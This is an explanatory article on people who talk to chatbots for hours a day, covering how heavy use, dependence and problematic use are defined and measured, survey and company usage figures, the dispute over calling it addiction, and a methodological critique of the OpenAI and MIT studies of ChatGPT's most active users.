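# People who talk to chatbots for hours a day: how many there are, whether it is right to serve them, and how products should be designed

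## What counts as heavy use, and how it differs from dependence

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language, by text or voice. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the best-known chatbots have run on large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and which can reply fluently on almost any subject. Many people use them briefly, to look something up or tidy an email. Others talk to them for hours a day, writing stories with invented characters, confiding in a companion, asking for advice, or following one question into the next until late at night. Researchers, companies and legislators disagree about whether those hours do harm, partly because they use the same words for different things.

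A heavy user is someone who talks to a chatbot for an hour or more on most days. This threshold is a convention, and individual studies set it differently. Because it measures only time, it can include people who neither need the chatbot nor suffer from using it, and miss people who need one badly but use it for only a few minutes a day.

### Companions and assistants

A companion chatbot is a product sold for sustained social or emotional conversation. Examples are Replika, which offers each user a persistent virtual friend or partner, and Character.AI, where users talk and role-play with a large cast of characters. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot sold for many tasks, including writing, coding and planning. Companionship use means talking to any chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, whatever its maker intended. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich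 Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) points out that people do this on assistants as well as on companion apps.

Emotional dependence on an assistant often starts by accident. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare the process to a friendship at work. A woman asks for help with a tense email to a colleague and mentions how angry she is. The chatbot fixes the email and acknowledges her anger, so she explains more, and the next time she is upset she goes straight to talking about her feelings. The chatbot is available at midnight, when her friends are asleep, and she doesn't risk embarrassing herself or wearing out anyone's patience. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. Because the analysis covers people who ended up with a companion, it shows that people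 can come to have one this way, but not how many of those who vent over an email do.

### Hours, dependence and harm

Emotional dependence means feeling that one needs the chatbot and being distressed when separated from it. Problematic use means compulsive use that harms health, work, study or relationships. Researchers measure both with questionnaires in which people rate how far they agree with a series of statements. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) drew on several such scales. Two of the statements it used, neither of which mentions time, are "Honestly, I always need AI chatbots to be available," from the Affective Dependence Scale, which covers emotional dependence, and "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot," from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale.

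One person can score high on some of these measures and low on others, as two invented users illustrate. Tomás, a student, spends three hours most nights asking ChatGPT about Byzantine history, then shipbuilding, then whatever the last answer brought up. He misses morning seminars and hands in work late. He has no feelings about the chatbot, and when the service goes down he reads Wikipedia instead. He is a heavy user with a high score for problematic use and a low one for emotional dependence. Ruth, a bookkeeper, talks to her Replika for fifteen minutes before bed. She does her job well and sees her sister every week, but a failed login leaves her close to tears. She is not a heavy user, and she has a low score for problematic use and a high one for emotional dependence.

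If Tomás's three hours fell during the summer vacation instead, most of the harm would disappear. He would probably give the same answer to the statement about absorption, which is a weakness in that statement, since a good novel also absorbs people.

Similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment or with heavy reliance on the chatbot to manage one's emotions, according to *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that some of the scales may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who could not meet a deadline without a chatbot might agree that he always needs one available, and mean nothing emotional by it. Newer scales try to make such distinctions. The editorial *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* describes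 a 15-item AI Attachment Scale, which Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 participants. It scores closeness to the AI separately from using it in place of human contact, so a person can score high on the first without scoring high on the second.

People who use chatbots define dependence differently again. Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 online, all of whom used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but on average they disagreed with the statements on the dependence scales. Their median response to "I think I am emotionally dependent on AI chatbots" was 1 out of 5, the lowest possible. They described dependence as turning to the chatbot first for everything and handing over schoolwork, decisions and sometimes the management of their feelings. Several felt their skills were fading, and one wrote, "I almost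 feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot."

The researchers conclude that the scales fit these users badly. But only five of the 74 used chatbots for company, so the group's low score for emotional dependence may be correct. Stronger evidence for the researchers' conclusion is that the group also tended to reject the statement "I rely too much on AI chatbots," which isn't about emotion.

### Why hours are hard to count

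Time spent is also hard to measure accurately. Many studies ask people to estimate their own use, which is difficult for someone who picks up a phone thirty times a day. Company records avoid this problem but cover only one company's product, so records of a person's ChatGPT use leave out the time they spend on Character.AI.

Analysts also have to decide how to convert recorded messages into minutes of use. Suppose someone types from 8:00 to 8:40, leaves the window open over dinner, and types again from 9:30 to 10:00. If an analyst ends a session (one continuous stretch of conversation) after thirty minutes of silence, this person had two sessions and 70 minutes of use. If the analyst allows an hour of silence, the person had one session of two hours. Counting messages instead avoids the problem of idle time but distorts use in another way, because six long passages of role-play can take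 longer to write than forty one-line questions. Spoken conversation is continuous, but people can talk while driving or cooking, so an hour of voice and an hour of typing may involve quite different amounts of attention.

The aspect of time a study measures also matters. Milton and colleagues asked how long ago people had started using chatbots, how their use had changed, how often they used them, and how long each session lasted. Self-described dependent users differed from the rest in frequency (several times a day against several times a week) and in how much their use had grown, but not in session length. However, the researchers counted a difference only if it survived correction for 70 comparisons and exceeded 0.7 standard deviations, so a modest link with session length could have gone unreported.

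The choice matters in practice because companies and lawmakers act on what they can count. An engagement metric is a number that a company uses to track or increase use, such as minutes per day, messages per session or return visits. A break reminder is a dismissible message, shown after a set time, that suggests stopping. A time cap locks users out for a period after they reach a time limit. A reminder triggered by a long session would reach Tomás, but not Ruth or a person who opens the app forty times a day for three minutes each time.

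### Three patterns of overuse

People who say they cannot stop using chatbots use them in different ways. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of British Columbia, is the most detailed attempt to sort them. The team searched Reddit for forums discussing the problem, using words such as "addiction," "hooked" and "obsession." A language model then ranked each forum's posts from between ChatGPT's release and April 2025 by how closely their meaning matched chatbot addiction. The lead researcher screened the top 100 in each forum by hand, and the team added up to three top comments for each post that remained. Three coders read the resulting 794 entries and kept the 334, from 14 forums, that they judged relevant. Their independent labels agreed fairly well once they included only people describing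 their own use (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The largest group, with 125 entries, was escapist role-play. These users build fictional worlds and characters with the chatbot and come to prefer them to daily life. Some had already struggled with maladaptive daydreaming, meaning fantasy so absorbing that it interferes with living, and found that a chatbot made their daydreams interactive. The ability to customize every character and run several storylines at once seemed to keep them using it.

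Pseudosocial companionship accounted for 86 entries. In this category, users are emotionally attached to the chatbot as if it were a real person and often put it ahead of actual relationships. They were drawn partly by its constant agreement and affection, and a few also liked knowing that they could not hurt it.

Only 13 entries described the "epistemic rabbit hole", the researchers' term for compulsive, open-ended questioning that harms work and well-being, often while the user believes the time is productive. Tomás fits this pattern. So few cases can suggest the pattern but not establish it. Another 110 entries were not assigned a type. Sexual content appeared in 23 entries and was not concentrated in any one pattern.

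The distinction may matter for anyone trying to cut down. In 18 of 19 entries about taking up hobbies or a substitute such as writing or drawing, role-players rated it helpful. Making human connections helped all four companionship users who reported trying it, but none of the three role-players who did. These numbers are tiny and come from people who chose to post, but they make sense because a friend does not supply the story a role-player is missing.

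Shen and colleagues also noticed that people's use spread into more simultaneous conversations, more kinds of task and more kinds of emotional support. Users seldom described needing ever more hours, so measuring time alone would miss this change.

The study cannot show how common any of this is, because the team looked for people who thought they had a problem. Loneliness was a recurring theme among the companionship users, but the study also cannot show whether it came before or after the chatbot use. There are two competing explanations. The social substitution hypothesis is that time with a chatbot replaces human contact and weakens its benefits. The social compensation hypothesis is that people with little human contact turn to chatbots to make up for it. Both could be true of the same person at different times.

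### The dispute over "addiction"

Shen and colleagues use the word "addiction" deliberately. They compared the posts with six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths uses to define behavioral addiction: the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), alters their mood, takes growing amounts to satisfy (tolerance), causes distress when it stops (withdrawal), conflicts with the rest of life, and draws them back after they try to quit (relapse). Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. Senior author Dongwook Yoon complained in UBC's announcement of the study, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, that "some researchers deny it's even a real issue." The psychiatrists Treuer and Incze (2026) also argue, in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, for treating intensive chatbot use within a behavioral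 addiction framework, partly because of rare cases in which vulnerable users developed psychotic symptoms.

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) began the skeptics' case by questioning whether there was enough evidence of real harm or impaired functioning to justify the addiction label. A critical review followed in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo compared what 12 original studies of social robots and chatbots, two of them preprints, had measured with strict psychological definitions. In attachment theory, for example, a true bond means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore, and suffers when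 separated. Liking a chatbot and using it daily does not meet that definition. The team concluded that the studies demonstrated neither attachment in this sense nor a distinct behavioral addiction, and that involvement with social AI covers a wide spectrum.

That conclusion concerns what researchers have shown so far, and it rests on only 12 studies. The set is not exhaustive, the original search logs no longer exist, and the review stops at 2025, before the UBC paper appeared. A separate synthesis of 51 papers, *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It found that trust, attachment, problematic use and dependence refer to different processes, and it rated none of the 22 empirical records above moderate in evidential weight.

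The Reddit posts answer one of the skeptics' points. People report lost schoolwork, neglected relationships and repeated failed attempts to quit, and it would be odd to dismiss all of these reports. But a team that searches for people who call themselves addicted will find accounts that resemble addiction. The posts also didn't describe tolerance in its usual form, so the researchers suggest counting spreading use instead. That may be right, but a criterion is less convincing if researchers can redefine it when they don't find it.

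No official diagnosis of chatbot addiction exists. The nearest recognized condition is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization defines by impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continuation despite harm, typically over twelve months. To establish a chatbot equivalent, researchers would need to conduct clinical interviews and follow users long enough to see whether the pattern lasts and whether something else, such as depression, explains it better. "Problematic use" is the safer term for what researchers have documented, because it means compulsive and harmful use without implying a distinct disorder.

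## How many people talk to chatbots for hours a day

Only the companies that run chatbots have the logs needed to count heavy users directly, and they release averages or nothing. Most national surveys measure how often people use chatbots, not for how long. The surveys can still give upper limits on the number of heavy users, and a few smaller studies narrow the range.

### How often people use chatbots

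In February 2026 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half never used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily, including 12% who did so several times a day and 4% who chose "almost constantly." Many of that 4% are probably heavy users, but these answers measure how often people use chatbots, not how long they spend on them. Someone who sends ChatGPT a line every half hour at work might choose "almost constantly" and spend twenty minutes on it in total, while a person who does three hours of role-play each evening would answer "about once a day."

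Daily chatbot use is about as common among adults in their 30s and 40s as among younger adults. Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026) reports daily use by 34% of people aged 30 to 49, 31% of those aged 18 to 29, and 7% of those 65 and over. Work probably explains much of this, since 38% of employed adults use chatbots for their jobs.

Using a chatbot for company is much rarer. In the same survey, 10% of American adults said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). The 4% includes anyone who ever uses a chatbot for companionship, so the share who do so for an hour or more on most days should be well below that. This estimate assumes that people answered honestly and recognized what they do as companionship. Someone who started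 by getting help with an email to a colleague and now vents to the chatbot every night may not think of it that way.

In September and October 2025, Pew surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17. *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reports that 64% of them used chatbots, and about three in ten of all those surveyed did so at least daily. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* adds that 12% used them several times a day and 4% almost constantly, the same shares as among adults a few months later. By comparison, 21% of the teenagers used TikTok almost constantly.

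Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 24% used AI daily. The survey treated the summaries at the top of search results as AI, so a child who looks up a homework question every afternoon counts as a daily user without ever opening a chatbot. Of the children who used AI, 5% discussed their feelings or personal problems with it every day, and 20% thought a month without it would be somewhat or very hard. Among daily users, 42% thought so, though some may have been thinking of schoolwork.

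An earlier Common Sense survey specifically about AI companions found a higher rate of daily use, 13% of those aged 13 to 17, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. The results need not conflict, since many teenagers talk to a character for fun and never mention a personal problem.

Results from British surveys depend heavily on the wording. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that 33% of 2,028 people in the UK had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. It counted companionship, emotional support and social interaction as emotional purposes. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 people aged 16 and over in the autumn of 2025. In its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 54% used AI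 tools, and 12% of those users did so "for conversational purposes," or about 6.5% of all adults. Someone who once asked ChatGPT for comfort after a breakup would count towards the institute's 33%, but might well not tell Ofcom that they used AI for conversation.

### How long they talk

Few surveys ask how many minutes people spend with chatbots. *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025), a survey for the Autonomy Institute, a British research organization, asked roughly 1,150 people in the UK aged 18 to 24 how long they spent with an AI companion each day. Forty-five percent answered "not at all," 47% chose 30 minutes, 6% chose 60 minutes, 1% chose 90 minutes and 1% chose two hours. About 8% therefore reported an hour or more. Of these surveys, this one comes closest to a national estimate of heavy companion use in one age group.

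The estimate is rough. Respondents had no option between zero and 30 minutes, and none above two hours. Only 15% said they used a companion daily, yet 55% gave a daily time above zero, so many must have averaged over the week or rounded up. They came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. They also seem to have understood "AI companion" loosely, and many were probably thinking of ChatGPT. About 79% had used a companion, but only 10% gave friendship as a reason, while 50% wanted life advice.

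The same survey suggests that people can feel dependent on a companion without spending hours a day with it. Seventeen percent said they sometimes felt dependent on a companion and used it more than they would like. More than half of this group must have spent less than an hour a day, even if it included everyone who reported an hour or more.

MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes another survey, of 404 people who regularly use companion chatbots. More than 90% reported sessions shorter than an hour. Just 15% used the chatbots every day, and another 42% a few times a week. This suggests that very long use is unusual even among people who like these products. But short sessions can still add up to hours a day. Someone who talks for forty minutes before work, at lunch and again in bed spends two hours in total.

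### Why Character.AI's average is so much higher

The best-known company figure looks very high next to these answers. According to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*, Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, put average use at 80 minutes a day when the company had 20 million monthly active users. In March 2023, the company had claimed that active users spent "up to" two hours a day, which is a maximum and gives little information about other users.

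The typical user may talk for much less than the average of 80 minutes, because a few heavy users can raise the mean. Suppose an app has 100 users, of whom 90 chat for 10 minutes a day and ten chat for four hours. The total is 3,300 minutes, so the mean is 33 minutes, more than three times as long as most of them chat. The ten heavy users account for 2,400 of those minutes, or about 73%. If they cut back to two hours each, the app's average would drop by more than a third, to 21 minutes, even though the other 90 users' habits had not changed.

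Chatbot use probably has this lopsided shape, which is one reason surveys and company averages seem to differ so much. The best test is a Stanford survey of adult Character.AI users, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*. The researchers asked how much time per day people had spent chatting there over the past week, with answers in bands numbered 1 to 6. The mean answer was 2.75, which falls between "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes."

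That average can't be compared directly with 80 minutes, though it looks like only half an hour or so. The bands get wider as they go up, so averaging their numbers gives too little weight to the longest days. Someone who talks for twenty minutes scores 2, and someone who talks for four hours, twelve times as long, scores only 6. The published standard deviation, 1.52, allows a better estimate. The table shows 100 invented answers with exactly the survey's mean and standard deviation, and a plausible number of minutes for each band.

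| Band | Score | People (invented) | Minutes each (assumed) | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 minutes | 1 | 26 | 5 | 130 |
| 10-30 minutes | 2 | 24 | 20 | 480 |
| 31-60 minutes | 3 | 21 | 45 | 945 |
| 1-2 hours | 4 | 14 | 90 | 1,260 |
| 2-3 hours | 5 | 8 | 150 | 1,200 |
| More than 3 hours | 6 | 7 | 240 | 1,680 |
| All | 2.75 (mean) | 100 | 57 (mean) | 5,695 |

The average is 57 minutes. If each band keeps the same number of minutes, any other set of answers with the same mean and standard deviation on the survey's scale gives an average between 55 and 60 minutes. So the survey implies an average of nearly an hour, which is much closer to the company's figure than it first appears.

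Two surveys could agree almost perfectly on the average time people spend and still leave the share of heavy users uncertain. In the table, 29 of the 100 people average more than an hour a day, but other sets of answers that fit the published numbers equally well put that share anywhere from about one in eight to more than half.

Several things could account for the remaining gap between 57 minutes and 80. The survey covered adults, whereas The Decoder describes most of Character.AI's users as Gen Z or younger, and teenagers may talk for longer. Respondents also had to estimate a week of use from memory. The sample could be biased in either direction, because a survey misses people who would rather keep chatting than fill in a form but may also attract enthusiasts. Chat logs would avoid relying on memory, and 237 of the Stanford participants shared theirs. The regression results show that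 people who used chatbots more intensely were less likely to do so, although the accompanying text states the opposite. If the regression is right, the logs also underrepresent the most intense users.

The least visible reason is that "active user" can mean different things. Companies usually count a person as active if they open the product at least once in a given day, week or month. Someone who talks to a character for 80 minutes on each of six days in a 30-day month averages 80 minutes a day over the days she uses the product, but 16 minutes a day over the whole month. It is unclear from the reporting which kind of average Anand meant.

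Average time per user can be much lower when it is calculated over monthly users instead of daily users. Muldoon and Mullally, using data from the analytics company Similarweb, estimated that English-language companion apps had 68 million monthly users in October 2025 and 16 million on an average day. If the same share of Character.AI's monthly users opened it each day, an average of 80 minutes per daily user would be about 19 minutes a day per monthly user. The Decoder's ranking of Character.AI against TikTok (95 minutes), YouTube (84) and Instagram (70) holds only if all four companies' averages cover the same kind of user.

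FoxData's *Character.AI Enters AI Microdrama Market* puts average use of Character.AI far lower still, at eight or nine minutes a day over about three visits in April 2026. This is weak evidence, because FoxData is an app analytics seller estimating from outside Character.AI, and the article is largely about how to market apps. The estimate may also leave out people who use the website. Still, estimates for the same product differ ninefold, so an average is of little use unless it is clear whose minutes it includes.

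### Emotional conversations in company records

OpenAI and Anthropic have released figures based on what people write to chatbots, not how long they spend writing it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of users in any given week "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT." ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculated that 0.15% of them was about 1.2 million people. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the same rate, that would be about 1.35 million people. The rate may have changed, since OpenAI had by then trained the model to respond differently to people who say they prefer it to human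 company.

The estimate comes from the company's internal analysis of conversations, not from interviews or questionnaires. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are rare and difficult to detect and measure, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. Because they are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of other users can greatly inflate the estimate. At ChatGPT's current size, an error of one ordinary user in a thousand would add about 900,000 people, two-thirds of the estimated total. The analysis could also miss people who are deeply attached but never write anything that shows it.

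The 1.35 million figure is also not a count of heavy users. It would not include Tomás, however long he spent chatting, but it might include someone as attached as Ruth. Many or few of those 1.35 million people could be heavy users, and ChatGPT could have many times that number of heavy users in total.

This result differs sharply from the British survey, where 17% of young adults sometimes felt dependent, but the two are compatible. Survey respondents could answer "sometimes" based on their whole experience, while OpenAI's analysis looked for signs of attachment in one week of text from all kinds of users, including people who just asked for a recipe.

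In a 2025 study of emotional use of its assistant, Claude, Anthropic classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations on the free and Pro plans as "affective". It defined these as personal exchanges in which people seek things such as interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or sexual and romantic role-play because of an emotional or psychological need. ForkLog's *The Overstated Popularity of AI Emotional Support* reported that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of the sample.

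These are shares of conversations, and the shares of people or of time could be quite different. Pew's 4% of American adults who use chatbots for companionship is about 8% of those who use chatbots at all. Someone who has one conversation for companionship for every fifty about work would count fully in Pew's figure but hardly affect Anthropic's. Length matters too. If companionship and role-play made up 0.5% of conversations but each ran twenty times as long as the rest, they would take up about 9% of the total time. The multiplier is invented, but one would expect to find companionship in long conversations, because Anthropic noticed that longer counseling or coaching conversations occasionally turned into companionship, according to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025).

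Claude's users also differ from those of other chatbots. Most use it for work, and people who want a virtual romantic partner have better-known products to choose from. We can therefore infer little about ChatGPT from the 2.9% figure, and almost nothing about Character.AI.

In a later Anthropic analysis of one million conversations, users asked for personal advice in about 6% of them, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. More than half of those requests concerned health or careers, and a question about whether to accept a job offer may not involve any emotional need, so the figure doesn't show that emotional use had doubled.

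### The figure that no company publishes

No company publishes a breakdown of its users by daily minutes, such as how many spend less than ten minutes, an hour, or three hours or more. Character.AI's average of 80 minutes a day would result if every user talked for 80 minutes, or if 70% talked for ten minutes and the other 30% for just over four hours. Regulating or redesigning the product would be very different in these two cases.

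The companies could use their own logs to count the people who talk to chatbots for hours a day, though they would have to decide when an idle window stops counting as use. A table using Stanford's six bands would be enough, if it showed adults and minors separately and stated whether it covered everyone who opened the app that day or that month. It would replace a range of one in eight to more than half with a single figure, though it would not show who was lonely or whether the hours harmed anyone.

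## The OpenAI and MIT studies of ChatGPT's most active users

OpenAI has used its logs to study some of ChatGPT's most active users, although it did not publish how many hours they spent on it. In March 2025 the company and the MIT Media Lab released two linked studies. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first, an analysis of real ChatGPT conversations. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes in full the second, a four-week randomized trial.

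Within days, many readers would have seen the two studies reduced to a single causal claim. Fortune ran its report under the headline *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* (Nolan, 2025), although Nolan wrote more cautiously in the article that frequent use "may be linked" to loneliness. Neither study can establish that ChatGPT makes these users lonelier. They do provide useful evidence of how the most active users differ from one another, and of how easily a correlation with time spent using ChatGPT can mislead.

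### Who counted as a power user

Starting in late 2024, OpenAI ranked users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's real-time speech feature, by how many voice messages they sent each day. It added each day's top 1,000 to a group it called power users. Anyone added stayed in the group until the study ended, and the researchers analyzed all their later voice conversations. They compared this group with a random sample of other voice users. The researchers focused on voice because they expected real-time speech to encourage more emotional use than text.

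This method selects people by the number of messages they send rather than the time they spend, and one busy day is enough to qualify. Someone who practiced Italian aloud for six hours before a vacation would count as a power user for the rest of the study. Someone who typed to ChatGPT for four hours every night would never qualify. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, a joint summary for the public, calls the same people "heavy" users. Many of them probably talk for an hour or more on most days, but the study does not report how many.

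### How the classifiers worked

The team used a language model to analyze the conversations, and no person read them. The team wrote 25 classifiers, each a question about a conversation that the model answers with yes, no or unsure. One question is whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name such as "honey." Others are whether the user is seeking comfort, prefers the chatbot to people for emotional discussions, or seems distressed when it is unavailable. The researchers call these signs "affective cues," meaning moments when emotion plays a real part in the exchange.

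The classifiers run in two stages. Five broad ones first check the conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and dependence. The other 20 are narrower, and each runs only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, since most conversations contain little emotion, but the narrower classifiers never check a conversation that the first stage wrongly clears.

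The team ran about 36 million classifications on just over 3 million conversations. The joint summary describes this as an analysis of "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions," which seems to count classifications rather than conversations. Nolan repeated that figure.

Phang and colleagues checked each classifier only against a small set of internal examples, and they present the results as broad patterns, not as reliable judgments about single conversations. Long conversations were more likely to be flagged by mistake, because in the trial the model judged messages one at a time and one positive message was enough to flag the whole conversation. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of messages will wrongly flag about 5% of five-message conversations, but 63% of hundred-message ones. The researchers tried a correction for this, and the overall pattern held, although the heaviest users scored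 relatively lower than before.

The classifiers may also miss some of the heaviest users. Their instructions tell the model to ignore the content of any fictional story that the user wants help writing. That makes sense when the user is a novelist, but it could hide escapist role-play, the most common pattern in the Reddit posts that the UBC team collected.

### What the most active users were doing

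Most power users showed few emotional cues. The researchers looked closely at the roughly 6,000 who held more than 80% of their conversations in English. On most classifiers, the majority of these users had a positive result in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The rates rose steeply only in the top tenth, where a small number of people triggered a classifier in more than half of their conversations.

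The researchers ranked the users separately for each classifier, so the 600 people in the top tenth may differ from one classifier to the next. The people whom ChatGPT most often called "honey", for example, may not be the ones who most often sought comfort. The share of power users with a high rate on at least one classifier could therefore be well above a tenth.

As a group, power users triggered every classifier more often than the comparison group, in some cases more than twice as often. The two groups differed much less in their answers about themselves on a short pop-up questionnaire that OpenAI showed them in mid-November 2024. It received 4,076 responses, 1,743 of them from power users. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority of either group held these views. They also expected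 to be slightly more upset if its voice or personality changed. The comparison group was slightly more likely to enjoy casual conversation with it.

The small differences may partly reflect who saw the questionnaire. It appeared only on ChatGPT's website, while Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones, so heavy voice users who never opened the website could not answer. About 400 people both answered and had enough English conversations to classify. Those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which is some evidence that the classifiers detect what they are meant to.

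The team also examined whether emotional use grew over the three months. For the roughly half of power users with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations containing a given cue. Most of the lines were flat or sloped downward, but a small group of users had lines that sloped upward.

This is evidence against the idea that heavy users of ChatGPT usually become steadily more attached to it. It is not strong evidence, because people entered the group only after an exceptionally busy day. Any growth in attachment before that day had already happened, and use often falls back after a peak. The researchers also had no information about users' lives, so they could not tell whether the people with rising lines were responding to ChatGPT or to something else, such as a divorce.

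### How the trial worked

For the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 adults in the United States and paid $100 to those who finished. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and instructions to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of those recruited, 981 (39%) completed the study.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes and one of three conversation types. In one mode, participants could only type. In another, they used a voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and to reflect the user's emotions. In the third, they used a voice instructed to be formal and efficient and to keep its distance. Some participants received a personal prompt each day, such as a request for help reflecting on a treasured memory. Others received an impersonal one, such as a request for help with budgeting, and the rest could talk about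 whatever they liked. This made nine groups with an average of 109 people.

The researchers measured four outcomes with questionnaires and compared them with how long each person used the chatbot.

| Outcome | Scale | First measurement | People who used the chatbot longer reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | Start of study | More loneliness |
| Socializing with people | 0 to 5 | Start of study | Less socializing |
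| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 | More dependence |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | End of week 1 | More problematic use |

Dependence and problematic use were first measured after a week of chatting, so the results don't include any change during that week.

On average, participants finished the month slightly less lonely than they started, but they also socialized less. Neither change is strong evidence of chatbots' effects, because the trial had no group that went without one. Loneliness might have dropped anyway, for example because some people signed up during a bad week. Phang and colleagues list the missing comparison group among the things they would change if they ran the trial again.

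The results are also less certain because many people dropped out. The analysis included only people who completed the main surveys, never missed more than three daily surveys in a row, and had at least ten conversations in their assigned mode. Someone who quit because the chatbot was tedious or upsetting would not appear in the results. The smallest of the nine groups still had 99 people, but people who finish a month of daily surveys may differ from those who do not.

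### What mode and topic changed

The researchers assigned mode and topic at random, so they could test whether either affected people. The result for mode depends on the analysis. In one regression that Fang and colleagues report, neither mode nor topic had a detectable effect. When the researchers controlled for time spent, people who used either voice finished the study less lonely, less dependent and with less problematic use than people who typed. This advantage faded as use increased, and people who spent longer with the neutral voice socialized less and had more problematic use than people who typed.

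Controlling for time spent can make the comparison between voice and text less fair. Suppose ordinary users stay for ten minutes when the chatbot has an engaging voice, but only unusually lonely people type for that long. Comparing ten-minute users would then mean comparing ordinary voice users with unusually lonely text users, and voice would seem to reduce loneliness even if it had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Random assignment made the groups similar at the start, but they may not stay similar once the researchers sort people by time spent, which the assignment itself may have changed.

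An engaging voice may lengthen conversations when people can talk about what they like. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common of the nine conditions among the tenth of participants who used the chatbot most. Among people who could choose their own topics, small talk took up a larger share of conversations as total use rose. According to the joint summary, however, the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

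The results for topic are more surprising. People given personal prompts, such as ones about their memories, reported more loneliness but less emotional dependence and problematic use than people with no set topic. These differences disappeared among people who used the chatbot for longer. Impersonal conversations, such as ones about a budget, tended to go with greater emotional dependence, especially among heavier users.

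The dependence scale may partly measure practical reliance, as critics of these scales suspect. Practical help may also lead to attachment, as it did for the woman who wanted help with an email. Or the result may be due to chance. The researchers could compare each of two modes with text and each of two topics with open conversation, on four outcomes, and check whether each difference changed with time spent. Of those 32 comparisons, one or two would pass the usual test of significance by chance. "Heavier" use in this trial also meant minutes, not hours, so the finding is a weak basis for designing a product, though it is a good reason to include people like Tomás in future studies.

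### Why the link with time is hard to interpret

The researchers randomly assigned mode and topic, but each participant decided how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. The link between time and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomized trial.

Together, the two studies show how such correlations can mislead people about cause and effect. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 real ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers found emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, there was no clear sign of more cues in voice, and averaged across messages there were more in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Similarly, people who are becoming lonelier may choose to talk for longer.

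Participants who socialized less at the start of the trial went on to use the chatbot slightly more. The correlation was −0.09, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one, so it accounts for less than 1% of the differences in time spent. Time spent was more strongly correlated with the change in socializing, at −0.217, but this accounts for only about 5% of the differences in that change.

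Fang and colleagues adjusted for how much people socialized at the start, and longer use still predicted less socializing at the end. The adjustment accounts for differences on the first day, but not for anything that happened later. Suppose Ruth had joined the trial and her sister had moved abroad in the second week. Ruth would have seen less of her family and probably talked to the chatbot more, so her results would look as if the chatbot had reduced her social life.

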